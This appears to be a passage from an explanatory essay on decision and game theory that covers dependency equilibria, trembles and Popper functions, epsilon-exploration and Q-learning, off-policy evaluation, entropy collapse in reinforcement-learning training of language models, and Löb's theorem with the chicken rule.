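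In their example, the models give joint cooperation a probability of 1 - ε and joint defection a probability of ε, which makes q equal to 1. The payoffs are 2 for joint cooperation and 1 for joint defection, so each agent cooperates, sees the other cooperate and observes nothing that contradicts its beliefs. This is a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which every agent does what is best given its own beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens. If the sequence had used independent slips, the agents' beliefs would have fitted the same observations just as well, but defecting would have been worth 3 and cooperation would not have been an equilibrium.

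An agent could derive the link from its initial beliefs instead of simply being given it. Meulemans and colleagues illustrate this with two identical agents that play repeatedly, care only about the current round and don't know that they are identical. Each gives an initial probability α to the hypothesis that the other is a copy. Otherwise, it assumes that the other's policy is an independent draw from the same pool as its own. Let m be the probability that a policy drawn from that pool would have made the moves seen so far. The agents cooperate when

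α > m / (1 + m)

which is the same as saying that each now considers it more likely than not that the other is a copy. Before the first round m is 1, so α has to exceed 1/2. Every round in which the two make the same move can lower m, because fewer policies fit the record. If α is 0.2, the agents defect until m drops below 1/4 and cooperate from then on. But m may never drop that far. If policies that always defect against a defector make up 40% of the pool, m stays at 0.4 or above, and the agents defect forever.

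In both cases, the agents never see one of them defect while the other cooperates. Whether they end up cooperating depends on α and on the pool. Meulemans and colleagues argue for a large α on grounds of simplicity, because the description of a universe with two identical agents is roughly half as long as that of one with two different agents of similar complexity. That may be a good reason for an initial belief, but the agents still haven't observed what happens when one of them deviates.

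They also define an equilibrium in which all the agents share one method for filling the gaps. The method mixes the true distribution of behaviour, with weight 1 - ε, and a "dependency distribution" d, with weight ε, that describes how the agents' policies may be related. If the agents never take action A, only d contributes to its probability, and the probability of an outcome B given A is:

ε × d(A and B) / (ε × d(A)) = d(B|A)

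The ε cancels, and the limit returns exactly the number that the theorist put into d.

If the completion can be chosen freely, an agent can justify almost any policy. Meulemans and colleagues prove this for a more general setting, in which agents must also learn what rewards their actions bring. For any environment and any deterministic policies, some set of beliefs and completions makes those policies a subjective embedded equilibrium. Each agent only needs to believe that any departure from its policy would be disastrous. Since it never departs, it never finds out otherwise. They conclude that such agents need robust exploration to test their beliefs.

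### Spohn's dependency equilibria

The idea of an equilibrium with linked choices goes back to the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn. In *Dependency Equilibria*, Spohn (2007) writes that the idea had occurred to him 24 years earlier and that he had put it aside. He returned to it to show that cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma played only once can be rational.

A dependency equilibrium is a probability distribution over the players' joint choices. Every action with positive probability must be at least as good as the player's alternatives, where the player values each action by what the others are likely to do given that action. Spohn interprets the probabilities as beliefs about the players, not as mixtures they deliberately choose. His concept differs from a correlated equilibrium, in which players receive private signals that may be related, and a player who considers ignoring a signal keeps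 the same beliefs about everyone else. *Dependency Equilibria Extending Nash Equilibria to Entangled Belief Systems*, a later development of the theory, describes this as the difference between maximising conditional and unconditional expected utility.

In the prisoner's dilemma above, one dependency equilibrium has both players cooperating with probability 2/7, both defecting with probability 3/7, and each of the two mismatched outcomes occurring with probability 1/7. A player who cooperates expects the other to cooperate with probability 2/3, for an expected payoff of 2. A player who defects expects the other to cooperate with probability 1/4, for an expected payoff of 5/4 + 3/4 = 2. Both actions are equally good, and both players do better than the 1 they would get in the Nash equilibrium. Joint cooperation is better still. In an earlier paper, *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure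 of Decision and Game Situations*, Spohn (2003) identifies it as the Pareto-optimal dependency equilibrium, which means that no other dependency equilibrium makes one player better off without making the other worse off.

The 2/7 example involves no division by zero, but joint cooperation does. Spohn dealt with this with limits, as Portakal and Windisch (2024) explain. Portakal and Sturmfels (2022), in *Geometry of Dependency Equilibria*, avoid the division by multiplying the conditions out into quadratic equations in the joint probabilities. The Nash equilibria are the solutions in which the players' choices are independent.

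With x for joint cooperation, z for joint defection and y for each mismatched outcome, the equation for the prisoner's dilemma is:

3x(y + z) = (5y + z)(x + y)

Joint cooperation satisfies this equation because y and z are zero, which makes both sides zero. Joint defection satisfies it for the same reason. If the equation allows the two mismatches to have different probabilities, any other outcome in which a player is certain to take one action also satisfies it, including the one in which one player always cooperates and the other always defects. That outcome can't be a dependency equilibrium, since the cooperator gets 0 and would get at least 1 by defecting, whatever q is. Portakal and Windisch prove that every dependency equilibrium satisfies the equations, but this example shows that the converse is false, because multiplying both sides by zero removes information that the limits contain.

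The equation also recovers the threshold near joint cooperation. If y and z are both tiny, it reduces to z ≈ y, so q ≈ 1/2, where the two actions are equally good.

*Two Notions of Best Response* interprets a similar perturbation as exploration of density zero, meaning that the agent does try the action, but in a share of rounds that shrinks to zero. How the agents explore then determines q. It is 0 if they explore at separate random moments and can be 1 if they share a random number generator.

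### When the assumed mistake is damage

The agent that goes right only after a cosmic ray has damaged it is an example of how a limit can exist and still be useless for choosing. With the earlier figures, the value of going right was -90 given that the agent did it, though an undamaged agent would have got 10 by going right. The conditional value is still -90 when rays strike one time in a trillion, so its limit as strikes become rarer is also -90.

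What would change it is another way of going right. Suppose the agent also goes right with probability δ for some harmless reason, while the chance of a damaging ray is s. Going right is then worth

10 - 100 × s / (s + δ)

If δ equals s, the value of going right is -40. It exceeds the 5 available on the left only when δ is more than 19 times s. An agent could get a usable value by making harmless randomness that much more likely than damage, but being slightly unsure of itself would not be enough. Soares and Fallenstein add that an agent that reasons from the damaged case would pay a significant sum to have itself reset if it went right. This plan would make sense for a damaged agent, but an undamaged one would be wasting its money.

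The example is a reply to the common suggestion that a real agent facing the five-and-ten problem can never be certain of its action, because its hardware might fail. Demski and Garrabrant argue that an agent considering an alternative action usually shouldn't be imagining a hardware failure. Uncertainty about the situation doesn't necessarily help either, because an agent that is 95% sure it faces a five-and-ten problem can still make the usual mistake when reasoning about that case.

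The link between going right and being damaged has the same mathematical form as the link between two copies' defections. An evidential reasoner who accepts q = 1 for the copies therefore needs a reason to reject -90 for the path. One possible reason is that the copies' link comes from the reasoning that produces the choice, whereas the damage bypasses that reasoning. But the conditional probability doesn't record where the correlation comes from.

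### Conditional probabilities without division

All these limits exist to avoid dividing by zero. Another approach is to stop defining conditional probability by division. A Popper function, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, takes P(B|A) as basic and allows it to have a value even when A has probability zero. It must still obey the multiplication rule:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B|A)

This removes the need for a sequence of trembles. In Myerson's game, player 1 needs only a belief about what player 2 has done if player 2 has not played C. M is the best reply when player 1 believes that, in that case, the probability of R is at least 1/3, which is equivalent to a ≤ 2b. In the prisoner's dilemma, q is the probability that the other copy defects, given that this one does.

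Lexicographic probabilities are another alternative. The agent has a ranked list of probability distributions and considers each one infinitely more important than the next. It compares actions using the first distribution and uses the second only to break a tie. Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1991) use beliefs of this kind to characterise perfect and proper equilibrium. *Lexicographic Refinements of Nash Equilibrium* motivates the approach by arguing that a refinement should follow from what self-interested players prefer, and so needs a decision-theoretic justification.

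In Myerson's game, player 1's first distribution puts all its weight on C, where T and M are both worth 0. If the second distribution divides its weight equally between L and R, T is worth -4 and M is worth -3.5, so player 1 prefers M. If the second puts all its weight on L and leaves R for a third, as properness requires, T is worth 1 and M is worth 0, so player 1 prefers T. The choice between T and M therefore still depends on an assumption about L and R, even without mistakes or the factor ε.

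These formalisms do impose some constraints. Classical logic supported both +10 and -10 for going right, but a Popper function can't give probability 1 to both. Its values must also stay consistent as the agent learns more, because the multiplication rule still applies after conditioning.

But coherence doesn't make the value correct. When A has probability zero, the multiplication rule doesn't determine P(B|A), just as division didn't in the five-and-ten problem. An agent's second distribution can coherently put all its weight on "takes the 10 and gets nothing", and that agent will keep taking the 5. It can correct the belief only if it knows how the bills pay out, or if it takes the 10 and observes what it gets.

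## How does random exploration teach a learner about actions it avoids?

In the repeated five-and-ten problem, the learner that happened to take the 5 first never found out what the 10 was worth. Epsilon-exploration makes it take the 10 occasionally. Under the usual version, the epsilon-greedy rule, the learner takes the action with the highest estimated value with probability 1 - ε, and with probability ε it picks uniformly at random from all k actions. Every action therefore has at least an ε/k chance of being taken, however low its estimate.

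With two bills and ε at 0.1, the learner initially takes the 10 with probability 0.05 in each round. It takes about 20 rounds on average to try the 10 for the first time, and the chance of going 100 rounds without trying it is less than 1%. After the first try, its estimate for the 10 is correct, and it takes the 10 in 95% of rounds. It then earns an average of 9.75 dollars per round, compared with 5 if it had never explored and 10 if it could stop exploring once it had learned the value of the 10.

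One try is enough here because the bill always pays the same amount. Suppose instead that the better option pays 20 or 0 with equal probability. Half of all learners see a 0 on the first try and go back to the 5. After the nth try of an action, the learner corrects its average Q by a fraction of the error:

Q ← Q + (R - Q) / n

where R is the latest reward. If the second forced try pays 20, the average rises to 10 and the learner switches. If it pays 0 again, the learner has to wait for a third. In a standard textbook test with 2,000 randomly generated problems, each with ten noisy actions, a learner that never explored settled on the best action in only about a third of them. In the others, its early tries of the best action had gone badly and it never returned. Learners with ε at 0.1 usually found the best action sooner than those with ε at 0.01, but they could never take it more than 91%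 of the time.

### Q-learning and the need for endless tries

Many actions matter mainly because of where they lead. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, estimates the value of each state-action pair including everything that follows. When the agent takes action a in state x, receives reward r and arrives in state y, it updates one number:

Q(x,a) ← (1 - α) Q(x,a) + α [r + γ max Q(y,b)]

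The maximum runs over all actions b available in y. The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves, and the discount factor γ makes later rewards count less. If the old estimate is 4, the reward is 1, the highest estimate in y is 10, α is 0.5 and γ is 0.9, the new estimate is 2 + 0.5 × (1 + 9) = 7.

*Q-Learning* (Watkins and Dayan, 1992) proved that Q-learning's estimates of action values converge with probability 1 to the true values under optimal behaviour. The proof assumes a finite number of states and actions, a separate table entry for each state-action pair, bounded rewards, and learning rates that shrink neither too fast nor too slowly. Its most important condition is that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. Watkins and Dayan concede that this may look strong, but add that no method could guarantee finding an optimal policy under weaker conditions when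 outcomes are random.

Their proof shows why the condition matters. They imagine writing each experience on a card and stacking the cards in order, with the agent's initial guesses on the bottom card. To evaluate an action in some state, they search down the deck for cards with that state and action. At each match, a biased coin toss determines whether to replay the experience on the card or keep looking. The Q-learning estimates are exactly the optimal values in this card game. If the agent has never tried an action, no card matches, so the search always ends at the initial guess. If the agent has tried it three times with α at 0.5, the search still reaches the bottom one time in eight. The other seven-eighths of the estimate rest on three experiences, which may have been unusual. Removing the effects of both the initial guess and chance requires an unlimited supply of matching cards.

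With a fixed ε, the agent tries every action an unlimited number of times, as long as it keeps returning to every state. The same can be true of a shrinking ε if it shrinks slowly enough. With two actions and an ε of 1/n on the nth visit to a state, the expected number of tries of the action with the lower estimate grows without limit, though it reaches only about 7 in the first million visits. If ε is 1/n² instead, the expected total over infinitely many visits is only 0.8, and the agent may never try that action. Exploration can therefore shrink toward zero as a share of the agent's choices while the agent still learns the value of every action, but the theorem sets no limit on how long this takes.

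### Two correct values at the edge of a cliff

Because the Q-learning update uses a maximum, the agent estimates what each action would be worth if it took the best action at every later step, even while it explores. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, calls this off-policy learning, as opposed to on-policy learning, in which the agent learns the value of the policy it is currently following. SARSA, the standard on-policy method, uses almost the same update but replaces the maximum with Q(y,b), where b is the action the agent takes next.

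The cliff-walking task shows the difference. An agent has to cross a grid from the lower left corner to the lower right, and the squares between those corners are a cliff. The reward is -1 for each step and -100 for stepping off the cliff, which also sends the agent back to the start. The shortest route runs along the cliff's edge and takes 13 steps, while a route along the top of the grid takes 17.

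Consider a square on the edge from which the goal is ten steps away. With perfect play afterwards, moving right is worth -10, moving up or left is worth -12, and moving down is worth -100 - 13 = -113. Q-learning passes the maximum, -10, back to the square before. An agent with ε at 0.1 picks each of the three worse moves with probability 0.025, so if SARSA started from the same estimates, it would pass back an average of

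0.925 × (-10) + 0.025 × (-12 - 12 - 113) ≈ -12.7

The same penalty applies on every square along the edge. Over ten squares, the agent falls on about 22% of crossings, so the top route is better despite its four extra steps. With ε at 0.1, Q-learning learns the route along the edge and SARSA learns a longer, safer one. While both are still exploring, the SARSA agent collects more reward, even though Q-learning has the correct values for an agent that never moves at random.

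Both sets of values are correct, Q-learning's for an agent that will stop exploring before it is put to use and SARSA's for one that will keep exploring. Game theorists face the same choice between perfect equilibrium, in which players allow for their own future mistakes, and quasi-perfect equilibrium, in which they don't. If ε gradually falls to zero, the two methods learn the same route.

### What an avoided action costs to measure

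Exploration also leaves records, from which an analyst can estimate how a different policy would have done. The difficulty is that the records contain each action as often as the old policy chose it. Inverse-propensity estimation corrects for this by weighting each reward. Let p(a) be the probability with which the old policy took action a, and let t(a) be the probability under the new, or target, policy. For N records with actions A and rewards R, the estimate is

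(1/N) Σ R × t(A) / p(A)

If μ(a) is the average reward of action a, each term has the expected value

Σ p(a) × [t(a) / p(a)] × μ(a) = Σ t(a) μ(a)

which is the value of the target policy. To evaluate a policy that always takes one particular action, the analyst multiplies each reward that followed this action by 1/p and counts all other records as 0. An action that the old policy took once in 200 decisions gets a weight of 200.

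When p is 0, the weight is 1/0 and the cancellation no longer works. A computer running the formula may return an estimate of 0 instead of an error, because the action never appears in the records and its weight is never computed. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, point out that this estimate has no variance, so it looks perfectly precise. If rewards run from 0 to 1, the missing action looks worthless. If they are costs, written as negative numbers, 0 is higher than every recorded reward and the missing action looks best. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020) warns that such data can "drastically mislead" a learner. A company can prevent this by keeping the probability of every action above some ε, as *Effective Evaluation using Logged Bandit Feedback from Multiple Loggers* (2017) notes.

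A positive p makes the estimate correct on average, but a small p makes it unreliable. Suppose the outcome is yes or no, for example whether a listener plays a recommended song, and the action succeeds with probability μ. A single record contributes 1/p with probability pμ and 0 otherwise. Its average square is therefore μ/p, and the variance of the whole estimate is

(μ/p - μ²) / N

If an ε of 0.1 is spread evenly over 20 actions, the agent takes each avoided action with probability 0.005, or about 100 times in 20,000 decisions. If the action succeeds half the time, the success rate measured over 100 tries has a standard error of √(0.25/100) = 0.05, which is too imprecise to tell a success rate of 50% from one of 55%.

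The weighted formula has a larger standard error, 0.07 after 20,000 decisions. It needs about 40,000 decisions to reach 0.05, because it divides by the expected number of tries (100 in 20,000 decisions) instead of the actual number. If the action is tried 110 times and succeeds 55 times, the formula gives 0.55, although the actual success rate is 0.50. A common variant, the self-normalised estimate, divides by the actual total of the weights and has a standard error of 0.05 after 20,000 decisions.

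Game theorists can let their trembles shrink towards zero because they already know the payoffs. A learner has to estimate them from its own decisions, and if it tries an action with probability 0.0005 instead of 0.005, it needs ten times as many decisions for the same precision. If the number of decisions is fixed, a tiny probability can even give a worse estimate than never trying the action. With 1,000 decisions (N), a probability of 0.0001 and a true success rate (μ) of 0.5, the weighted estimate is 0 about 95% of the time, and it jumps to 10 if a single success turns up. Its mean squared error is about 5, compared with 0.25 for never trying the action and reporting 0. Douglas and colleagues show that, by this measure, including an action is certain to help only if its probability exceeds roughly 1/(μN), which is 0.002 in this example. They don't recommend leaving actions out on these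 grounds, since an analyst who does so learns nothing about them.

Analysts often cap the weights to reduce variance, a technique that *Double Clipping* (2023) describes as widely used. If the full weight is 200 and the cap is 50, an action with a true success rate of 0.5 gets an estimate of 0.125 on average. The cap therefore makes a rarely tried action look worse than it is, which discourages the learner from trying it again.

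Distributing the randomness unevenly can help. Douglas and colleagues simulated a service with 10,000 possible recommendations and a target policy that chooses among the ten best. When the service collected data by choosing among the ten recommendations that looked best according to noisy estimates, 1,000 observations gave the same accuracy as 100,000 observations collected by choosing among all 10,000 with equal probability. Equal probabilities, as in epsilon-greedy exploration, protect best against the worst case only if the designer knows nothing about either the rewards or the policies to be evaluated.

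### When the world supplies the variation

Some learners get the data they need without any forced randomness. Suppose a driver always takes the road with the lowest estimated travel time. The main road takes 20 minutes, except on one day in ten, when a jam makes it 60. The driver believes the side road takes 40 minutes, but it takes 15. On the first jammed day, the driver takes the side road, learns how fast it is, and uses it from then on.

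This works because the side road is equally fast on both kinds of day. If jams on the main road spill over and slow the side road to 30 minutes, the driver learns to expect 30 minutes, keeps to the main road on clear days and never discovers that the side road takes only 15 minutes on those days. Natural variation has given the driver an estimate that is wrong for clear days, just as records of agents that went right only after cosmic ray damage can give the wrong value for an undamaged agent going right. Choosing a road at random on clear days would have avoided the problem.

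*Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) develops a method for records in which a policy never took certain actions in certain situations.

A lender that approves every applicant with a credit score of at least 700 and no one else, for instance, has no record of loans to people with lower scores. But applicants at 699 and 701 are much alike, so which side of the cutoff they fall on is almost random. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* uses such cases through an "approximate propensity score", roughly the share of nearby situations in which the policy takes the action. The method assumes that the difference in average reward between two actions is the same in every situation. According to the paper's conclusion, this may be implausible in some applications. The side road that slows down during jams is an example.

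### Beliefs that only an experiment would correct

Without forced or natural variation, a wrong belief can last forever. In van Damme's game, for example, player 1 can keep taking 1 and never learn that handing the move to player 2 could bring 3. Game theorists call this a self-confirming equilibrium because nothing that happens in play contradicts the players' beliefs. It is not a Nash equilibrium if player 2 would choose sensibly, since player 1 would then gain by handing over the move.

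Suppose player 1 believes player 2 has a 10% chance of choosing sensibly, which makes handing over the move seem worth 0.3, and holds this belief as firmly as someone who has seen player 2 choose sensibly once in ten tries. Four sensible choices in a row would raise the estimated chance to 5/14, just above the 1/3 at which handing over the move becomes worthwhile. With ε at 0.1, player 1 hands over the move about once in 20 rounds, and so starts doing it by choice after about 80 rounds. Player 1 at first expects to lose 0.7 each time it hands over the move, but actually gains 2.

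Players can also hold beliefs that cannot all be true. Suppose two firms have a dispute, and each gets 2 if they settle. If either refuses, an arbitrator who doesn't know which one refused awards 5 to one firm and nothing to the other. Each firm is convinced that the arbitrator would favour its opponent, so they settle every time. But at least one firm must have an even chance or better of winning, so refusing is worth at least 2.5 to it. If both firms had correct beliefs, they would not both settle. A single exploratory refusal by either firm would show both how the arbitrator decides.

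In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) prove that a much more capable reasoner can get stuck in the same way. The reasoner is AIXI, an idealised agent that gives every computable environment a positive prior probability, updates on everything it observes and plans perfectly. AIXI learns to predict the value of its own actions, but in general not the value of actions it doesn't take.

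For any computable policy and an ordinary prior ξ over environments, one can construct an environment ν that behaves exactly as ξ predicts while the agent follows the policy, but gives reward 0 forever after the first deviation. The agent's new prior mixes the two, with weight 1/2 on ν and δ/2 on ξ, where δ is a small number. As long as the agent follows the policy, ν and ξ predict the same observations, so its probability for ν stays at 1/(1 + δ).

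With rewards between 0 and 1, a deviation can then be worth at most δ/(1 + δ). If δ is 0.05, the agent is about 95% sure that any deviation leads to ruin, and it values deviating at no more than 0.048. It will follow the policy as long as it expects more than 0.05 from doing so, even if another policy would earn close to 1. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. They show that a suitable prior can make AIXI imitate any computable policy almost perfectly.

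No probability in this example is zero. The agent considers the true environment possible and has a well-defined value for every action, so it doesn't need trembles to define those values. But it lacks evidence, which a single random deviation could provide. Since ν predicts a reward of 0 after every deviation, any other reward would immediately reduce ν's probability to zero. If ν were the true environment, however, the deviation would be a disaster.

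AIXI's prior depends on the programming language used to describe environments, with shorter descriptions getting more weight. A dogmatic prior needs a peculiar language. Leike and Hutter agree that their choices are unlucky or adversarial, but they know of no accepted criterion for a natural programming language that would exclude them. In sequence prediction, the choice of language causes only a limited number of errors because the errors show up in the data, but the bias can last forever when an agent chooses its own data. Leike and Hutter mention an added exploration component and deliberate optimism about unknown environments as possible remedies.

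### Why single random steps fail on long plans

A random deviation corrects a belief about one action. It does much less for a plan that pays off only when many unusual actions occur in a row. Suppose a reward lies at the end of a corridor, the agent must go right ten times in succession to reach it, and its current estimates favour going left at every step. With two actions and ε at 0.1, each step to the right has a probability of 0.05. All ten occur together with probability

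0.05^10 ≈ 10^-13

or about once in ten trillion tries. A simulator running a million tries per second would need nearly four months on average. For a plan of twenty steps, the figure is about one in 10^26.

The Q-learning theorem still applies, because the probability of reaching the reward is positive and the agent will reach it eventually. A larger ε raises that probability, but the agent then uses less of what it has learned. An agent that acts completely at random uses none of it, and gets through the corridor once in 1,024 tries. Small rewards along the way would make the problem much easier, since the agent could then learn the first step to the right before it had to find the second.

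Another solution is to randomise over whole plans. In Thompson sampling, the agent draws a hypothesis about the environment at random, weighted by how probable it thinks each one is, and follows the best plan for that hypothesis for some time. If it gives a 1% probability to the hypothesis that there is a reward at the end of the corridor, it will walk the whole corridor in about one of every hundred draws. *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) compared this method with epsilon-greedy Q-learning in a small maze with a single source of reward, and Thompson sampling did clearly better. It was still slow because it kept committing to useless plans, and in 50 runs it never found the reward within the first 50 steps. Thompson sampling also had a set of candidate maps to draw from, whereas Q-learning starts without a model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the exploration method.

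### Exploration in language-model training

Training language models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards involves long plans of this kind. The model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks them, and training makes the successful answers more likely. Each answer is a sequence of hundreds or thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words). The model draws each token at random from its own probabilities, so it explores without a separate exploration rate ε.

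Epsilon-greedy exploration would work badly for a language model. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and ε at 0.01, a 1,000-token answer would contain about ten tokens chosen uniformly at random, nearly all of them nonsense. Any particular sensible alternative would gain a probability of only one in ten million at each step. *PAEC* (2026) similarly objects to rewarding randomness evenly across an answer, because doing so can shift probability to tokens that are unlikely for good reason.

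A learner that explores only by sampling from its own probabilities can learn to stop exploring. Suppose a model solves a problem by method A half the time and by method B a tenth of the time, and fails otherwise. Both methods earn the same reward. In the simplest kind of update, training reinforces A five times as strongly as B because the model samples A five times as often. B's share of the correct answers shrinks, and the model samples it even less in the next round.

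Researchers track this process through entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability:

H = -Σ p log p

Two equally likely tokens have an entropy of 0.69, and a split of 99% to 1% has an entropy of 0.06. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run in which a search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps, and the agent stopped exploring. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports the same pattern in eleven models from four families. Within the first twelfth of training, entropy fell by 73% and the models made 76% of their eventual gains. The results fit the formula R = -a exp(H) + b, where R is performance, H is entropy, and a and b are constants. If the formula holds, performance can't rise above b - a, its value when entropy is zero.

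Later experiments suggest that the trade-off between entropy and accuracy is not fixed. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model and added an entropy bonus whenever entropy fell below its starting level. Entropy dropped at first, recovered and then fluctuated around that level. Accuracy on a competition mathematics test kept rising and overtook that of a model trained without the bonus, whose entropy had collapsed.

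A change to the training rule can also preserve entropy. The common method GRPO stops raising a token's probability once it has grown by 20% in a round of updates. A token at 80% can therefore climb to 96%, while one at 1% can reach only 1.2%. Raising the upper limit to 28%, known as Clip-Higher, gives rare but successful tokens more room to grow. In experiments by Jin and colleagues, this change prevented entropy from collapsing and even increased it.

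More randomness does not always help. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) describes an opposite failure, in which noise overwhelms the learning signal, and finds that performance stalls later in training even with Clip-Higher. *STARE* (2026) reports that sampling at a higher temperature, which flattens the model's probabilities, delays the collapse but does not prevent it.

Entropy is also an imperfect measure of useful exploration. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) notes that entropy may fall because a model has lost valuable methods, but also because it makes fewer errors or words the same solution in fewer ways. A more direct test is to count the problems a model can still solve given enough attempts. In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) did this for several models before and after reinforcement learning, with thousands of attempts at most questions. One model with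 1.5 billion parameters, whose developers had taken several measures to keep it exploring, solved 48 questions that its base model never had but failed to solve 175 that the base model had.

The same training made the model far more reliable. On hard graph-colouring problems, a closely related version succeeded on 96% of first attempts, compared with 12% for the base model, and both solved every problem when given 2,048 attempts. On a leg-counting task, it succeeded on 28% of first attempts, compared with 4% for the base model, but with 1,024 attempts the base model solved more problems, 40% compared with 30%.

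These models give every possible token a positive probability, so in principle overlap always holds. But if a model solves a problem once in 100,000 attempts, 8,192 attempts have only about an 8% chance of producing a success. Wu and colleagues also found that some models came to choose tokens more randomly while their final answers became less varied. As in the corridor, randomness in individual steps did not produce variety in the plans.

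*Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) traces much of the loss to the start of the answer.

 

*Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* reports that, in arithmetic puzzles, training shifted the probabilities of opening moves 11 to 16 times as much as those of later steps. The models could still carry out the methods they neglected once started on them. Interventions on the opening moves restored up to 38% of the lost range of solutions without lowering first-attempt accuracy.

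A model can also learn to solve problems that it initially fails. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) followed 3,795 problems on which a model had failed all eight of its first attempts. By the end of training, the model had solved about 65% of them at least once. Some of these were within reach from the start, since a model with a 10% chance of success fails eight times in a row 43% of the time. But average accuracy on these problems also rose to about 49%, which is more than luck with extra attempts would explain. Unlike the learner with two bills, the model can get better at one problem by practicing another, so it doesn't have to stumble on every solution separately.

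## What is the chicken rule, and why does it need no randomness?

A learner that avoids the 10 dollar bill has no data about it. An agent that has the complete source code of its world can work out what each bill pays without data. But such an agent can still take the 5, and thinking for longer doesn't help. The cause is Löb's theorem, and the chicken rule is a way to block its effect.

### How a valid proof leads to the 5

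Löb's theorem is about formal theories that can express claims about their own proofs, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. It holds that if a theory proves "if P is provable, then P is true", it also proves P. With □P for "P is provable", this is:

□(□P → P) → □P

By Löb's theorem, a theory can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only for sentences P that it proves anyway.

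The proof uses a self-referential sentence C, which is equivalent to "if C is provable, then P". If C is provable, the theory can also prove that C is provable, and from these two facts it can prove P. The theory already has "if P is provable, then P", so it can conclude "if C is provable, then P", which is equivalent to C. C is therefore provable, and P follows.

Demski and Garrabrant apply the theorem to a simple agent. Let A be the bill the agent takes and U the money it gets. The universe is a program that pays 5 if A is 5 and 10 if A is 10. The agent knows the source code of both programs, including its own, and does the following:

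1. Search for proofs, up to some limit, of sentences of the form "if A = 5 then U = x, and if A = 10 then U = y", where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10.
2. If there is a proof with x greater than y, take the 5.
3. Otherwise, take the 10.

Let P be the sentence "if A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 0". Suppose P is provable and the agent searches long enough to find the proof. The agent then takes the 5, because 5 is greater than 0. U is then 5, so the first half of P is true. The second half is also true, because A is not 10 and a false statement implies anything. So if P is provable, P is true.

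This whole argument can be formalized in the theory, since it depends only on the code of the two programs. So P is provable by Löb's theorem, and the agent finds the proof and takes the 5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The proof is valid, and the theory proves only true sentences. The theory also proves "if A = 10 then U = 10", which is compatible with P because A is never 10. The mistake is in the agent's program, which treats "if A = 10 then U = 0" as a claim about what would happen if the agent took the 10, although the sentence is true only because the agent doesn't take it.

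### Shorter proofs and a little doubt

Demski and Garrabrant concede that their example is slightly rigged, because the agent takes the 10 only if its search fails. In a fairer example, the agent would look for any proof that gives a value to both actions and then take the better one. If it tries short proofs first, it finds the correct values after a few lines and takes the 10.

But this depends on the genuine proof being the shorter one. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (cousin_it, 2012) considers a universe that runs a long calculation before it pays out the 10. A genuine proof has to follow the calculation to its end, so it gets longer as the calculation does. The spurious proof stays about the same length, because the agent never gets to that part of the program and the proof can ignore it. If the calculation ended in a payment of 0 instead, the agent could make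 the right choice because of a spurious proof.

The main example in the same post is an agent that receives a proof from a separate program and acts on it only after checking that it is valid. The program searches only for a proof that the worse action is best. By Löb's theorem it finds one, and because every step of the proof is correct, it passes the agent's check and the agent takes the worse action.

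*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) shows that the order in which an agent considers possible payoffs matters too. The agent in this model goes through each action's possible payoffs in a fixed order, keeps the first one it can prove, and takes the action with the highest payoff. Suppose it starts with 0 for the 10 dollar bill and with 5 for the 5 dollar bill. If it were provable that the agent won't take the 10, "if A = 10 then U = 0" would also be provable. The agent would then keep 0 for the 10 and 5 for the 5, so it would take the 5. A proof that it won't take the 10 would therefore ensure that it doesn't, and by Löb's theorem there is such a proof. If the agent starts with 10 for the 10 dollar bill, the argument fails, because a proof that it won't take the 10 would lead it to keep 10 for that bill and take it.

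Doubt about the situation doesn't remove the problem either. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 5% chance that both bills are counterfeit and worthless. The 5 is worth 4.75 on average and the 10 is worth 9.50. But the sentence "if A = 5 the expected payoff is 4.75, and if A = 10 it is 0" works just as P did. If the sentence is provable, the agent takes the 5, which makes the sentence true, and so it is provable. The spurious proof relies only on the agent's output being a fixed fact about a known program, and doubt about the bills doesn't change that.

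### The rule and its proof

In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), Vladimir Slepnev, who posts as cousin_it, makes the chicken rule the first step of the agent's program:

1. If the theory proves "A is not a" for some action a, take a.
2. For every action a, find a value u for which the theory proves "if A = a then U = u".
3. Take the action with the highest value.

In the first step, the agent has to establish that certain proofs don't exist. An ordinary search could never finish doing this, so the agent has a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any given program will ever stop. The agent uses it to check whether a program that searches for a particular proof would ever find it.

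The rule works if the theory is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true. Suppose the theory proved that the agent won't take the 10. The rule would then make the agent take the 10, or another action the theory had also ruled out, so the theory would have proved something false. A sound theory therefore never proves that the agent will avoid any particular action.

This also gets rid of the spurious values. Suppose the theory proved "if A = 10 then U = 0". It also proves "if A = 10 then U = 10", which follows directly from the universe's code. U can't be both 0 and 10, so the theory would prove that A is not 10, but there is no such proof. The agent can therefore prove only a value of 10 for taking the 10 and a value of 5 for taking the 5, so it takes the 10.

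Slepnev originally wrote that if the rule fired, the theory would be inconsistent, meaning it would prove both a sentence and its negation, but changed "inconsistent" to "unsound" after a reader's correction. For the first action on the agent's list, consistency is enough. If the theory proved that the agent won't take that action, it could also prove that the rule fires and that the agent does take it. For actions further down the list, the proof needs soundness, since the theory might falsely prove that the rule had already fired for an earlier action.

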